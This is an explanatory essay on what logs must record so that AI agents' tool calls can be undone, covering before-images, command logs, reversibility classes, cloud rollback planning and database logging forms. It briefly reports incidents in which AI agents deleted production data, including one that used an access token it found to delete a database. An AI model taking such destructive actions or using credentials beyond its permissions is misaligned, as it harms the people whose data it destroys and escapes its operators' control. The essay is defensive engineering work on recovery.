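# Before-images versus command logs: what to record so that an AI agent's changes can be reversed

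## What a log must contain before a change can be reversed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. The model produces a tool call, which consists of the name of an operation and its arguments. A database server, an operating system or a mail service then executes the call and returns a result. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for coordinating several agents working on the same data, treats tool calls as the only way an agent observes or changes anything outside its own running text. The tool call is therefore the natural place to keep a log, although a call can affect more than its arguments suggest.

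A log of tool calls can store commands or copies of the data they change. A command log holds the operations and their arguments, but not the state they replaced. A before-image (or pre-image) is a copy of the affected data just before the change, and an after-image is a copy just after it. An undo record is what someone stores to reverse a particular change later, whether a before-image, a command, or a combination of the two. The terms come from database engineering. *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery* (Haerder and Reuter, 1983) explains which kind of record supports which kind of recovery.

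Agents make the old choice between before-images and command logs more pressing because they write to live systems quickly, and often nobody checks a call before it runs. A production database or running server cluster usually offers an agent no private copy to practise on, as Lyu and colleagues point out, so each write takes effect as soon as it executes. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly wiped a finished season. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relays an allegation that the coding agent Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. A complete command log of those deletions would list the file names but not the contents needed to restore the files.

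*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that carry stored state from one session to the next, and classifies 435 works by the operations each one deals with. Retrieving stored state appears in 269 of them and writing it in 200. Only 27, about 6%, expose any rollback mechanism, and none reports how often recovery from corruption succeeds or what resources it requires. The figure of 27 is uncertain because, in a blind second coding of 236 works, the two coders agreed on the rollback label for only 11 of the 19 works that either had marked. The count also combines reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished workflow, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment, and the last of these is rarer than the total suggests. Because the survey covers research works, it is weak evidence about commercial products. Still, most of its search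 rounds targeted rollback and related subjects, and a few misjudged labels would not close the tenfold gap between retrieval and rollback.

### Five calls on customer records

Suppose an agent working on a company's customer records makes five calls. It creates a new customer, and the server returns the id 871. It adds 30 to the credit of customer 412, which was 120. It sets that customer's phone number to 555-0199, replacing 555-0142. It deletes the 2 MB file contracts/412.pdf. Finally, it sends customer 412 an email.

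| Command-log entry | Before-image entry | What the command log lets one reverse | What the before-image lets one reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| create_customer (the new customer's details) | No such customer | The creation, if the log also holds the returned id: delete 871 | The same, and it needs the same id |
| add_credit (412, 30) | Credit of 412: 120 | The addition: subtract 30 | The addition: write 120 back |
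| set_phone (412, 555-0199) | Phone of 412: 555-0142 | Nothing | The change: write 555-0142 back |
| delete_file (contracts/412.pdf) | The file's 2 MB of contents | Nothing | The deletion: write the file back |
| send_email (412, text of the message) | No stored data that would help | Nothing | Nothing |

In the first row, the server chose the number 871, so that number is not among the arguments. With a log of bare commands, somebody would have to search for the new record by name. A before-image of "no such customer" is useless without knowing which customer it refers to. Storing each call's result alongside its arguments avoids the problem and adds only a few bytes to the log.

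In the second row, both records work, provided nobody else has changed the credit in the meantime. The choice matters in the third and fourth rows. The command log contains everything the agent did, including the new phone number, but not the old number.

Neither record can undo the email, because the email changed what the customer knows. In *The Transaction Concept*, Gray (1981) calls such operations "real" actions and gives cash dispensers and airplane wings as examples of devices that perform them. The only remedy left is to send a correction. This is compensation, a further action that makes up for an effect, as a refund does, without returning data to its exact earlier state, which is called restoration.

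A before-image does not guarantee restoration even for ordinary data. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which proposes a way to classify agents' actions by how reversible they are, sets three requirements for exact restoration: the prior state must have been recorded in full; whoever undoes the change must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help; and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An agent with permission to delete from the contracts folder but not to add to it fails the second requirement, even if it has a perfect copy of the file. If a delivery driver has already called 555-0199, the third requirement fails, because restoring the old number in the phone record does not undo the call. The choice between a command log and a before-image affects only the first requirement, but meeting the other two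 is of no use without it.

### Why some commands can run backwards and others cannot

The difference between the credit and the phone number is a matter of information, and a little notation makes it exact. Fix one tool call with its arguments, and let *f* be the function it applies to the data. If the data was in state *x* before the call, it is in state *y* = *f*(*x*) afterwards. Somebody who wants to undo the call later can read *f* from the command log and *y* from the system as it now stands. The earlier state must then be one of the states that *f* turns into *y*:

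{ *x* : *f*(*x*) = *y* }

The command log is enough if only one earlier state could have led to *y* under *f*. If two or more could have, *f* and *y* are not enough to determine which one to restore. A command can therefore be reversed from its log entry, whatever the data was, only if no two possible earlier states lead to the same *y*. Mathematicians call such a function one-to-one, or injective.

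Adding 30 can be reversed from the command and the current credit of 150, because only 120 gives 150 when 30 is added to it. Setting the phone number can't be reversed this way, because the result is 555-0199 whatever the old number was. The old number could have been any of ten million seven-digit numbers, and identifying it takes a little over 23 bits of information that the command log does not contain. Deleting contracts/412.pdf can lose far more information, since the path is left empty whatever file was there. For a 2 MB file, the missing information can run to 16 million bits.

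A capable agent could perhaps recover the old phone number from an earlier email, which would then serve as an accidental before-image. The most likely one is the agent's own transcript. If the agent read customer 412's record before changing it, the old number is in its context. But the transcript is unreliable. Lyu and colleagues describe how a value, once read, stays the same in an agent's context even after someone else changes the original, so the number in the transcript may not be the one the agent overwrote.

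Whether a function is one-to-one depends on which earlier states are possible. Subtracting 30 is reversible if credit may go below zero. If the system stops at zero, balances of 10, 20 and 30 all become zero, so the original balance can't be recovered from the result. Designers of reversible programming languages, in which every program can run backwards, have had to deal with this problem. *Reversible Computation with Stacks and "Reversible Management of Failures"* (2025) describes a language whose variables range over all the integers, including negative ones, so that every increment and decrement has an inverse. *Design and Implementation of a Reversible Object-Oriented Programming Language* (2017) sets out a further rule in Janus, a language that Christopher Lutz and Howard Derby created for a Caltech class in 1982. The rule is that the amount by which a program updates a variable may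 not depend on that variable. An agent that clears an account by subtracting the current balance from itself breaks this rule, and the subtraction reduces every possible balance to zero. The old balance can be recovered if the log entry reads "subtract 150", but not if it reads "subtract the balance".

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), Landauer called a function logically irreversible if its output does not uniquely determine its input, and argued that computers inevitably rely on such functions. In *Logical Reversibility of Computation* (1973), Bennett observed that erasing or overwriting data leaves a machine in a state that could have come from more than one previous state. He showed how to remove this ambiguity by adding a blank tape and recording each operation on it in enough detail that the present state and the last record together determine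 the previous state.

Bennett's condition specifies what any undo record must contain. Suppose a change *f* is applied to data in state *x*, and the log stores *r*(*x*). The record is sufficient if no two possible states give the same pair (*f*(*x*), *r*(*x*)). A before-image of all the affected data meets this condition for any *f*, because *r*(*x*) = *x*. For the credit, *r* can be empty because *f*(*x*) is already different for every *x*.

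A command log is enough to reverse a change if each entry determines what was there before. Bennett's machine keeps such a log. It is a Turing machine, an abstract model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Its history tape records only the number of each rule it applies, with no copies of old data. Each rule specifies both the symbol the machine reads and the symbol it writes in its place, so the rule's number is enough to recover the old symbol. A phone tool could work the same way. If the agent had to call set_phone with both the old number and the new one, and the server refused the call whenever the old number did not match, the command log alone would be enough to reverse the change.

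Hoey, Ulidowski and Yuen (2017), in *Reversing Imperative Parallel Programs*, give a procedure for meeting the condition in ordinary program code. Before each plain assignment, their method pushes the variable's old value onto a stack. If a variable starts at 1 and is then set to 3 and later to 5, the stack holds 3 on top of 1, and the reversed program takes them off in that order. The method records nothing for additions and subtractions. It also stores which branch the program took at each if-statement, because the test may give a different result when the program is reversed. They prove that the reversed program restores the starting state exactly. Agents meet the same difficulty with any tool that updates a record if it exists and creates it if it does not. The arguments look identical in both cases, but undoing an update means writing the old values back, while undoing a creation means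 deleting the record.

Bennett credits Landauer with the point that a history tape only postpones the loss of information, since someone must erase the tape before reusing it. Similarly, the agent's deletion of contracts/412.pdf becomes final when a retention rule deletes the saved copy.

### Audit, redo and undo

What a log must contain depends on its purpose. An audit requires a record of who did what, when, and on whose authority. Redo, which repeats changes that a system has lost, for instance after a disk failure, requires either the commands or the after-images. Undo requires enough information to determine the earlier state. Gray's standard database log record serves all three purposes, with fields for the transaction, the time, the type of operation, the object, the old value and the new value. Without the old value, the record would be close to a command log with a timestamp.

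A log can satisfy an auditor without containing old values. Haerder and Reuter reproduce a small program that moves money between two accounts and then, under the comment "keep audit trail", inserts the date and the request message into a history table. The message contains both account numbers and the amount, which would be enough to reverse the transfer because the program only adds and subtracts. If the request had been to change a phone number, the same two columns would have looked just as complete but would have been useless for undo. The program's own undo command uses the database's recovery machinery, not the history table. Waghmare and Sufi allow that an audit log may meet their first requirement, the full record of prior state. Some do, but only if somebody decided to include old values, which are not always required for an audit.

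Conversely, if a log held only before-images, an administrator could restore the phone number, but the auditor couldn't tell which agent had changed it or why.

A log can hold enough to redo a change but not enough to undo it. The call that set the phone number includes the new value, 555-0199, which is the field's after-image, so a command log of overwrites is already a good redo log. (Replaying it from an old snapshot can sometimes recover an earlier state too, but then the snapshot supplies the missing information.) The call is also idempotent, meaning that a second run changes nothing further, which makes it safe to retry after a lost connection. But an idempotent call that changes data can't be reversed from its log entry alone. If *f* is idempotent, then *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every *x*, so *f* takes both *x* and *f*(*x*) to the same result. If *f* were also one-to-one, *x* and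 *f*(*x*) would have to be the same state, and *f* would never change anything. Setting the phone number and deleting the contract are both idempotent. Adding credit is not, so a careless retry would leave customer 412 with 180.

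## Sorting operations by whether their arguments are enough to reverse them

Once a write replaces a record's old state, that state can no longer be copied, so the developer of an undo log has to decide what to save before the agent starts work. This requires checking whether each tool's arguments are enough to reverse its changes. In principle, they are enough unless the same call could turn two different earlier states into the same result. Real tools are harder to sort because their names and descriptions rarely cover what happens in unusual cases.

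The same tool can also belong in more than one category. A write_file tool creates a file if none exists at the path, but otherwise overwrites the existing one. The classification therefore applies to forms of call, each defined by the tool, the kind of arguments it receives, and the situation in which it is called.

### A procedure for classifying a call

1. List everything that a successful call changes, including what other software does in response, such as sending a notification or starting another server. If nothing changes, there is nothing to undo.
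2. Check whether any of those changes reaches an outside party, and whether the caller has both an operation and the permission to put each one back. If a change has got out, or the caller has no way to put it back, the caller can't reverse the call whatever the log holds.
3. Ask whether two different earlier states could have led to the same result. If not, the command is enough.
4. If they could, look at what the server returns. A new id, a list of changed rows or a "nothing changed" flag may tell the earlier states apart, and then the log needs the command and the result.
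5. In every other case, save a before-image.

A call with several effects belongs in the same group as its hardest-to-reverse effect. If a tool's effects are unknown, it is safest to assume they can't be reversed. Waghmare and Sufi build both rules into their classification scheme.

| Group | Examples | What the log must hold | How to reverse the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments are enough | Add 30 to a credit that has no upper limit; rename a file to a free name | The command | Subtract 30; rename the file back |
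| Arguments plus the returned result | Create a customer; add a tag that may already be there | The command, and the new id or a flag for "added" | Delete the customer by id; remove the tag only if the call added it |
| Before-image needed | Set a phone number; overwrite or delete a file; move a file onto an existing one; run an UPDATE with a WHERE clause; replace a permission list | The old number, contents, rows or list | Write the old data back |
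| Caller cannot reverse it | Send mail; disclose data; make a payment that settles | Enough detail to work out a correction or a refund | Compensation at best |

The arguments of a rename are not always enough to reverse it. On Unix-like systems, a rename silently replaces any file that already has the new name. The command "rename draft.pdf to final.pdf" looks the same in the log whether final.pdf didn't exist or held last year's contract. If the tool refuses to run when the new name is taken, every successful rename can be reversed from its arguments. Otherwise, the log also needs the contents of any file the rename replaces.

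The UPDATE statement in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, belongs further down the table even when it only adds, because its arguments don't identify the rows it changed. Suppose an agent adds 30 to the credit of every customer below 100. A customer who had 90 now has 120, the same as customer 412, whose credit the statement didn't change. Neither the command nor the data is enough to tell which of the two was changed. Subtracting 30 from every customer below 100 would miss the first customer, who is now above that limit. If the database returns the ids of the changed rows, as PostgreSQL can, the command and the ids are enough to reverse an addition. If the statement sets a value instead, the log needs the old value of every changed row.

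Replacing a permission list has the same flaw as setting a phone number, because the call lists who now has access but not who just lost it. Granting access to one more person is easier to reverse, since the only missing information is whether that person already had it.

"Reversible" often means something looser than this. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort agents' actions into four classes and call an action reversible if some other action exactly undoes it. Their examples are creating and deleting a file, and setting and unsetting a flag. This definition suits their purpose of working out how easily an agent can change course halfway through a task, but it is a poor guide to logging. The action that undoes a deletion is "create this file with these contents", and the delete command doesn't include the contents. Unsetting a flag is the wrong way to undo setting it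 if the flag was already set when the agent acted. The paper classes deleting unique data without a backup as irreversible, but the designer of a log has to decide whether to keep that backup.

### Calls that did nothing, or less than they were asked to

Undo built from a command log can go wrong if it simply notes the opposite of each command and later runs the opposites in reverse order, as Mondal and Tilevich (2023) show in *Undoing CRDT Operations Automatically*. A CRDT (conflict-free replicated data type) is a data structure copied across several machines. Each machine updates its copy independently, and the copies agree once all the updates have arrived.

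Their example is a set that holds 1, 3 and 5. A program adds 2, adds 1, removes 3, adds 7, removes 4 and removes 2, which leaves 1, 5 and 7. Running the opposite operations in reverse order adds 2, adds 4, removes 7, adds 3, removes 1 and removes 2, which leaves 3, 4 and 5 instead of the original 1, 3 and 5. Adding 1 and removing 4 had changed nothing, because the set already contained 1 and did not contain 4, but their opposites removed the 1 and added a 4.

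The remedy is never to undo an operation that had no effect, a rule that applies well beyond CRDTs. Their tool, AUTO-UNDO, records an operation's opposite only when the operation changed something. In the example, it skips the opposites of "add 1" and "remove 4", and the remaining four steps lead back to 1, 3 and 5. It can detect a change in a set by comparing the set's size before and after the operation. Adding an item to a set therefore belongs with creating a customer, although it looks like adding credit. The item may or may not have been in the set already, and a log that discards results loses the one bit from the server that distinguishes the two cases.

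AUTO-UNDO needs no changes to the data library's code. A developer lists which operations are opposites and what counts as having no effect, and the tool wraps the library's functions. In tests with 100 to 500 updates on two JavaScript libraries, it added 2% to 5% to the running time. The tests measured speed and the choice of when to trigger an undo, but not correctness, which is supported only by the reasoning and the worked example.

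The published procedure also has a gap that matters for agents, because it gives the opposite operation the same arguments as the original. This works for a set, where the item itself is all that needs restoring. But in a table of phone numbers, the opposite of "remove the entry for 412" is "add an entry for 412", and the arguments don't include the phone number to restore. Comparing sizes would also miss an overwritten phone number, since the table stays the same length.

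A check for "no effect" misses operations that take only partial effect. Suppose customer 412's credit is 120 and the system caps credit at 140. Adding 30 raises it only to 140. Because the credit changed, AUTO-UNDO's rule would allow the reverse operation, but subtracting 30 leaves 110 instead of 120. The log has to record either the 20 that the server actually added or the old credit.

Deleting something that isn't there causes trouble mainly when an agent retries a delete. An agent deletes contracts/412.pdf, loses the connection before the reply arrives, and sends the delete again. The second call finds no file and, on many systems, reports success. If the log keeps only the latest before-image for each path, "no file" replaces the saved copy of the contract.

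How to undo an upsert (an update-or-create call) depends on whether it created a record or updated one. Many servers say which happened in their reply. Logging that reply is enough to reverse a creation, but an update has already overwritten the old values by the time the reply arrives. Reversing upserts therefore requires reading any existing record before each call, even if most calls create new records.

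### Calls that depend on their arguments or set off something else

A tool that accepts SQL can do almost anything, depending on the text it receives. Waghmare and Sufi warn against treating every statement that begins with SELECT as a read, because a SELECT can call functions that change data. In PostgreSQL, for instance, a SELECT that calls nextval uses up a number from a sequence. If invoices are numbered from that sequence, the next invoice skips a number.

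As a rule of thumb for writing such exceptions, they recommend giving a call a milder class only if it matches a narrow form known to be safe, never because it lacks an obviously dangerous word. An argument that is missing or fits no rule leaves the call in the tool's most severe class. Their software has 58 such rules covering 40 tools, and it gave the expected answer in all 738 checks. They derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show that the software follows the rules, not that the rules are right. In their own review, they missed an error in a suggested rating, which treated browser_find, a tool for searching a web page, as having no effect even though it has an option that writes the results to a file.

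A call can also have side effects through other software. For example, adding a row to a support database may trigger an email to a customer. If the email counts as an effect, the whole call belongs in the same class as sending mail. Waghmare and Sufi ignore incidental notifications and classify by the stored change alone. This labels fewer actions "irreversible", but it labels some actions restorable even though someone outside has already seen them. For an undo log, it seems better to record the row and the email as separate effects, because they need separate remedies.

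### Undo for rented servers

The most thorough early attempt to sort a whole set of operations this way came from cloud computing. Customers rent servers and disks from a cloud provider and manage them through its programming interface (API). They can't copy a saved snapshot back into the provider's systems, so they have to find API calls that restore the earlier state. An agent working through tools is in much the same position.

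Weber, Wada and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning*, built an undo system for Amazon Web Services, where running the inverse of each call in reverse order did not work. Detaching a disk from a running server, for example, may cause problems even though attaching it is easy. Auto-scaling was harder to undo. An auto-scaling rule starts and stops servers to suit demand, so an administrator who creates one may find extra servers running that a log of the administrator's commands wouldn't list. Terminating them doesn't help, because the rule starts new ones.

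They turned to AI planning, an older branch of artificial intelligence in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that leads from a start state to a goal. The planner needs a formal description of what each action requires and changes. Their system worked as follows:

1. The administrator issues a checkpoint command, and the system reads and stores the state of the cloud resources.
2. Later calls go through a wrapper around the provider's API.
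3. On a rollback command, the system reads the current state and gives it to the planner as the start, with the checkpoint as the goal.
4. The planner finds a sequence of calls, including fallbacks in case one fails, and the system turns it into a script and runs it.

No sequence of calls can restore a disk once the provider has deleted it, so the wrapper first only marks the resource as deleted (a "pseudo-delete") and carries out the real deletion when the administrator issues a commit. In the paper's example, somebody terminates a server, i1, that was running with a fixed address, e1. The rollback takes three calls: undelete i1, start i1, and associate e1 with it again. The terminate command's only argument is i1, so the checkpoint has to record that i1 was running and had the address e1.

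The following year, Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*, asked which operations an administrator could know were undoable before running them. Deletes had no reverse, and many other operations had only a partial one. Weber and colleagues point out that starting a virtual machine (a server simulated in software) is not the reverse of stopping it, because the resource id, the dynamic IP address and the creation time can't be restored. A patent by two members of the group, *Checking Undoability of an API-Controlled Computing System* (Wada and Weber, 2016), explains that after terminating a machine, a customer can launch a new one from the same image but can't recover the old id or public name if another customer has taken them.

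Whether it matters that some properties aren't restored depends on the job. Creation times are irrelevant when somebody undoes a change in the number of web servers, but the old IP address is essential if a partner's firewall admits only that address. Weber and colleagues had the user list the properties that must be restored and removed the others from the model, a step they called a projection.

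For each operation, the check considers every possible starting state and outcome, and the planner searches for a way back from each outcome to the starting state. If it finds none, the operation fails the check and the user is told why. Since the possible starting states are endless, the method builds a smaller set from what the operations require and change. One full check of 35 actions produced 1,330 planning problems and took 11.0 seconds, or about 8 milliseconds per problem. The result stays valid until somebody changes the projection. An administrator can also check a single operation against the current state just before running it. This avoids rejecting operations because of situations that never arise, but the system has to read the current state each time.

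The 11.0-second planning time is for a projection of the model from which they had removed unrecoverable errors and a few properties, and to which they had added a pseudo-delete and an undelete. A person had therefore dealt with the most awkward operations before the planner ran. Execution also took longer than planning. They measured about 145 seconds to carry out a ten-step plan.

### What came after the cloud planner

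The 2013 work offered a formal guarantee that any sequence of operations that passed the check could be undone. Daum, Torralba and colleagues, including Weber, partly withdrew that guarantee in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (2016). They write that, because of the shortcut that reduced the number of starting states, nobody could conclude with certainty that an operation was undoable.

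Their replacement treats the unknown parts of the starting state as uncertainty within a single planning problem, and lets the undo plan include checks of the current state and branch on the results. In one test problem, undoing "switch off" on a satellite instrument means switching it on and recalibrating it, and how to recalibrate depends on where the satellite is pointing. In another, undoing a flight means refuelling, flying back and refuelling again. The method often worked, although some problems were too large for it. The later paper *Rollback Mechanisms for Cloud Management APIs Using AI Planning* (2020) splits the search for a cloud rollback plan into parts that run in parallel.

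In this line of work, an action is "undoable" if, for every earlier state, some plan leads back to it. That doesn't mean the action can be reversed from the command log. Setting a phone number is undoable because, whatever the old number was, there is a call that sets it again, but the planner can't determine which number to set. Daum and colleagues' method therefore has to go through the possible old values of whatever the action overwrote and solve a separate problem for each. At the time of an actual undo, only a checkpoint or a before-image can identify the right value.

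*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies a related search to language-model agents. For each tool that changes something, a person records how it relates to other tools: it has an exact inverse, has an inverse within a limit, has a compensation with some loss, uses something up for good, or has an outside effect. The second category covers cases such as the capped credit, because the software checks the limit against the current data before it counts the inverse. The software then looks for an undo sequence, scores it by its weakest step, and blocks the call if the score is below 0.80.

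Average task scores rose in eight of the eighteen combinations of six models and three sets of customer-service tasks. On airline tasks, four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but scores often fell for the strongest agents and on retail tasks. Task scores don't measure prevented damage, so these figures mostly show how the blocking affects task performance. The software also approves calls without executing the undo sequence, and an entry in the hand-written list could be wrong.

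Pseudo-delete is now an ordinary product feature, usually called soft delete. Railway, a cloud hosting company, at first offered it only through its web dashboard. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asks for a disk volume deleted on April 13, 2026, and a Railway employee explains that the dashboard allows 48 hours for recovery but deletion through the API is immediate and permanent. Shortly afterwards, an AI agent found an access token on a developer's machine and used it to delete a production database. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) reports that API deletions now have the same 48 hours. Before that change, the caller had no way to reverse the deletion, though Railway was able to recover the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

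A soft delete changes the tool rather than the log. While the deleted item still exists, "undelete" with the same id restores it, so deletion moves up the table from needing a before-image to needing only its arguments. The rule about operations without effect still applies, so if the item was already in the bin when the agent deleted it, undeleting it would restore something another person had thrown away. The final removal is still irreversible. In Weber and colleagues' design, an administrator triggers it with a commit. Railway's software, as Abdelwahab describes on the company's blog, marks the volume and schedules its removal for a calculated time. Automatic removal means nobody has to remember to commit, but a mistake the agent makes on Friday evening may be permanent by Monday.

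### Why MCP's hints don't answer the question

The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, is a common interface through which agents call external tools, and it already lets the maker of a tool describe its behaviour. Four optional hints are available, each true or false:

- readOnlyHint: the tool changes nothing (false unless the maker sets it)
- destructiveHint: its changes may destroy something, as opposed to only adding (true by default)
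- idempotentHint: repeating the call with the same arguments is safe (false by default)
- openWorldHint: the tool deals with outside systems or people (true by default)

The protocol treats a tool without hints as dangerous in every respect the hints cover. It requires clients to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server, since a tool described as read-only can still delete files. Clients most often use hints to decide when to ask the user for confirmation.

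For undo, readOnlyHint is useful if it is true. The distinction between destructive and additive changes is close to the distinction between changes that can and can't be reversed from their arguments, but the two don't match. Creating a customer and adding credit are both additive, yet only reversing the first requires the returned id. Moving a file to the recycle bin might count as destructive, although it is easy to reverse. The most informative hint is idempotentHint, which was designed with retries in mind. No idempotent change can be reversed from the command alone, so a tool marked idempotent and not read-only always needs either its result or a before-image. A tool without the idempotent mark may still be idempotent, because the hint defaults to false.

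MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) mentions a proposed reversibleHint for tools whose effects can be undone, but a yes-or-no hint would not specify what to save first. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, an interest group is also considering hints that change from one call to the next, which would suit tools such as write_file. The maintainers judge a proposed hint by whether some client would act differently because of it, and a hint to save the old value first would pass that test. But they also hold that anything useful only if it is true belongs in enforced controls, and a wrong hint here means lost data.

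### The Reversibility Classes registry

Waghmare and Sufi have labelled real tools most extensively. As of November 2026, their registry sorted 536 tools on 20 MCP servers into five classes.

| Class | Meaning | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes no outside state | 333 | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | The prior state is on record, the caller can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | 31 | 5.8% |
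| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | 18 | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes changes to access, credentials and availability | 39 | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, destruction beyond recovery, or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | 115 | 21.5% |

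The registry lists 115 of the 203 tools that change something, or 57%, as irreversible. These are draft judgments made with AI help, on servers that the researchers picked, so the 57% is not a measurement. The irreversible class, R4, also combines effects that a log designer has to keep apart. It includes disclosures, which no record can reverse, and write_query, a tool for changing an SQLite database, where saved old values were enough to restore the data in the researchers' own tests. An operator may reclassify a call as R1 by declaring what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it, and by confirming before each call that the copy exists. If the copy fails, the call returns to its original class. A good part of the 57% may therefore be classed as irreversible only because nobody saves the before-images yet.

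A tool's class isn't enough to determine what kind of record an undo log needs for it. R1 would cover adding credit, creating a customer, and overwriting a file if a copy was saved, but the table at the start puts these in three separate groups.

The researchers also tested how often MCP's hints would have led to the same labels. They mapped read-only tools to R0, other tools that reach outside to R4, and the remaining tools to R3 if destructive and R1 if not. Of the 481 tools with hints to compare, 118 (24.5%) got a different label. The hints gave a more severe class for 85 of these and a milder one for 33.

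Most of the agreement comes from tools that only read. The hints matched for 280 of the 303 comparable tools in R0, but for only 83 of the 178 that change something. The figure also depends on how the hints were translated into classes. Of the 85 over-severe labels, 81 come from the decision to count every tool that reaches outside as irreversible. The hint itself does not indicate irreversibility, so a different translation would have produced a different figure. The translation also cannot produce R2, which accounts for all 13 mismatches in that class.

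Ten tools in R4 are more worrying because their hints mark them as read-only, while the draft labels mark them as having an effect. Either the hints or the labels are wrong, or they are based on different definitions of an effect. A client that relied on the hints would neither ask for approval nor save anything before running these tools.

The labels have had little independent checking. One of the two researchers, Sufi, reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, in 139 cases by approving AI-proposed ratings in batches. Only 75 ratings (50.7%) matched the registry, while 67 were more severe and six were milder. The sample deliberately included every tool in the two small classes R1 and R2, where disagreement was greatest. Weighted by class size, the match would be about 74%, but neither figure can establish the labels' accuracy because both rely on a single reviewer assisted by AI.

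The registry and the reviewer disagreed mostly on the labels that an undo log depends on. Of the 31 tools that the registry calls restorable, the reviewer agreed on one and relabeled fifteen as compensable, ten as hard to recover and five as irreversible. They differed partly because they made different assumptions, such as whether an outsider might already have seen the change and who would carry out the recovery. The researchers found a similar problem when they experimented with git_commit, which records changes in a code repository: its documented undo does not bring back a pending merge. A log designer could reasonably start from the registry's list of read-only tools, where the reviewer agreed with 28 of 34 labels. A "restorable" label needs a trial restoration of that tool, in the setting where the agent will use it, before anyone relies on it.

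## Choosing the level of detail: physical, logical and physiological logging

A developer who has decided that a call needs a before-image must still choose how to record it. The log could store customer 412's old phone number as a few bytes with an exact position on a disk, or as an entry that names the customer and the field. Both records contain the old number, but later changes to the surrounding data by other people and programs can make one useless while the other still works.

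### One phone number in three forms

A database keeps its records in pages, fixed-size blocks (commonly 8 KB) that it moves between disk and memory as a unit. *A Survey of B-Tree Logging and Recovery Techniques* (Graefe, 2012) distinguishes three forms of logging. Physical logging records the page, the position of the changed bytes within it, and copies of those bytes. Logical logging records the operation on the data, without a page or position. Physiological logging, whose name combines "physical" and "logical", specifies the page but identifies the record within it by its key or by a slot number, which the page maps to a position.

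Suppose the record of customer 412 is on page 5. The change of phone number could then appear in a log in any of these ways:

| Form | Log record | How to undo the change |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Page 5, bytes 2322 to 2323: before "42", after "99" | Write "42" into those two bytes |
| Physiological | Page 5, customer 412, phone: before 555-0142, after 555-0199 | Find customer 412 on page 5 and write 555-0142 back |
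| Logical | Customer 412, phone: before 555-0142, after 555-0199 | Find customer 412, wherever the record is now, and write 555-0142 back |

The physical record is tiny because only the last two digits changed, but physical records can also be very large. HCL Software's *Physical logging* describes a database server that copies a whole page before changing it. According to HCL Software's *Database server activity that is physically logged*, the server typically copies a page only before its first change after each checkpoint, a regular point from which recovery can start. That suits the goals of fast crash recovery and consistent backups. But if two programs change the page between checkpoints, the copy can't be used to reverse only the second change.

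Sources define these terms differently. Mohan, Haderle and colleagues (1992), in *ARIES*, a paper on a recovery method developed at IBM, call a record physical if it holds the old and new values of a field, and operational if it holds an instruction such as "add 5 to field 3 of record 15". Graefe bases the distinction mainly on how the record locates the change. It helps to decide separately how to identify the place and whether to store values or an operation. Microsoft's *SQL Server Transaction Log Architecture and Management* describes a log that stores either values or an operation, depending on the record.

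This matters for anyone comparing before-images with command logs. The logical record in the table is not a command-log entry, because it includes 555-0142.

### Size, location and repetition

| | Physical | Physiological | Logical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Copies of the changed bytes, up to whole pages | Page number, record, and the changed fields or the operation | Record, and the changed fields or the operation |
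| Depends on | Exact bytes | The page | The record's key |
| Undo fails if | The record moves at all | The record moves to another page | The record disappears or gets a new key |
| Applying it twice | Harmless | Harmless for a value, harmful for an addition or insertion | Harmless for a value, harmful for an addition or insertion |

When deletions leave gaps in a page, the database closes them by sliding the remaining records together. Graefe notes that with physical logging, moving the records requires a log record for the complete page, although no customer's data has changed. Physiological logging requires no log record for the move, since customer 412 is still on page 5. IBM's database system IMS logged byte ranges and so couldn't move records freely within a page. According to Mohan and colleagues, administrators had to run reorganisation programs frequently, which made the data less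 available to users.

Logical logging avoids the problem altogether and keeps the log small, but recovery becomes complex and possibly slow, because the database has to find every record again. Graefe wrote in 2012 that commercial production systems had not used it and that physiological logging was the method of choice. (VoltDB, an in-memory database, replays a log of commands from a snapshot.)

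A computer can crash again while it is recovering, and recovery then starts over, so it may repeat some actions. Writing old bytes back is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect, but adding 30 twice adds 60. *Operation Logging*, a University of Washington course slide, notes that a log of operations is smaller, but the database can no longer redo blindly because it must not insert a record twice. Early recovery methods required actions that were safe to repeat. ARIES instead tracks which actions it has already applied.

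An agent's tools use similar addresses. "Row 7, column C" of a shared spreadsheet is close to a physical address. If a colleague sorts the sheet, writing the old value back into row 7 puts it in the wrong customer's row. Line numbers in a text file have the same weakness. An undo record that holds the customer's id, the field name and the old value still works after the sort, provided the tool can find a row by its id.

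### How ARIES keeps track

A transaction is a group of operations that must take effect together or not at all. It ends with a commit, which makes its changes permanent, or with a rollback, which reverses them. The database works on copies of its pages in memory and writes them back to disk when convenient. If the computer crashes, the copies in memory disappear, and the disk may contain changes from a transaction that never committed and may lack changes from one that did.

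Undo removes unwanted changes, and redo reapplies missing ones. According to *Lecture 21* (Yu, 2025), a database needs undo records if changed pages may reach the disk before the transaction commits, and redo records if they may still be only in memory afterwards. ARIES allows both situations to reduce disk traffic and free memory, so it logs both kinds of information. An agent that calls a live service is a different case in Yu's scheme. Each write persists as soon as the service accepts it, so the agent's log needs undo information far more than redo.

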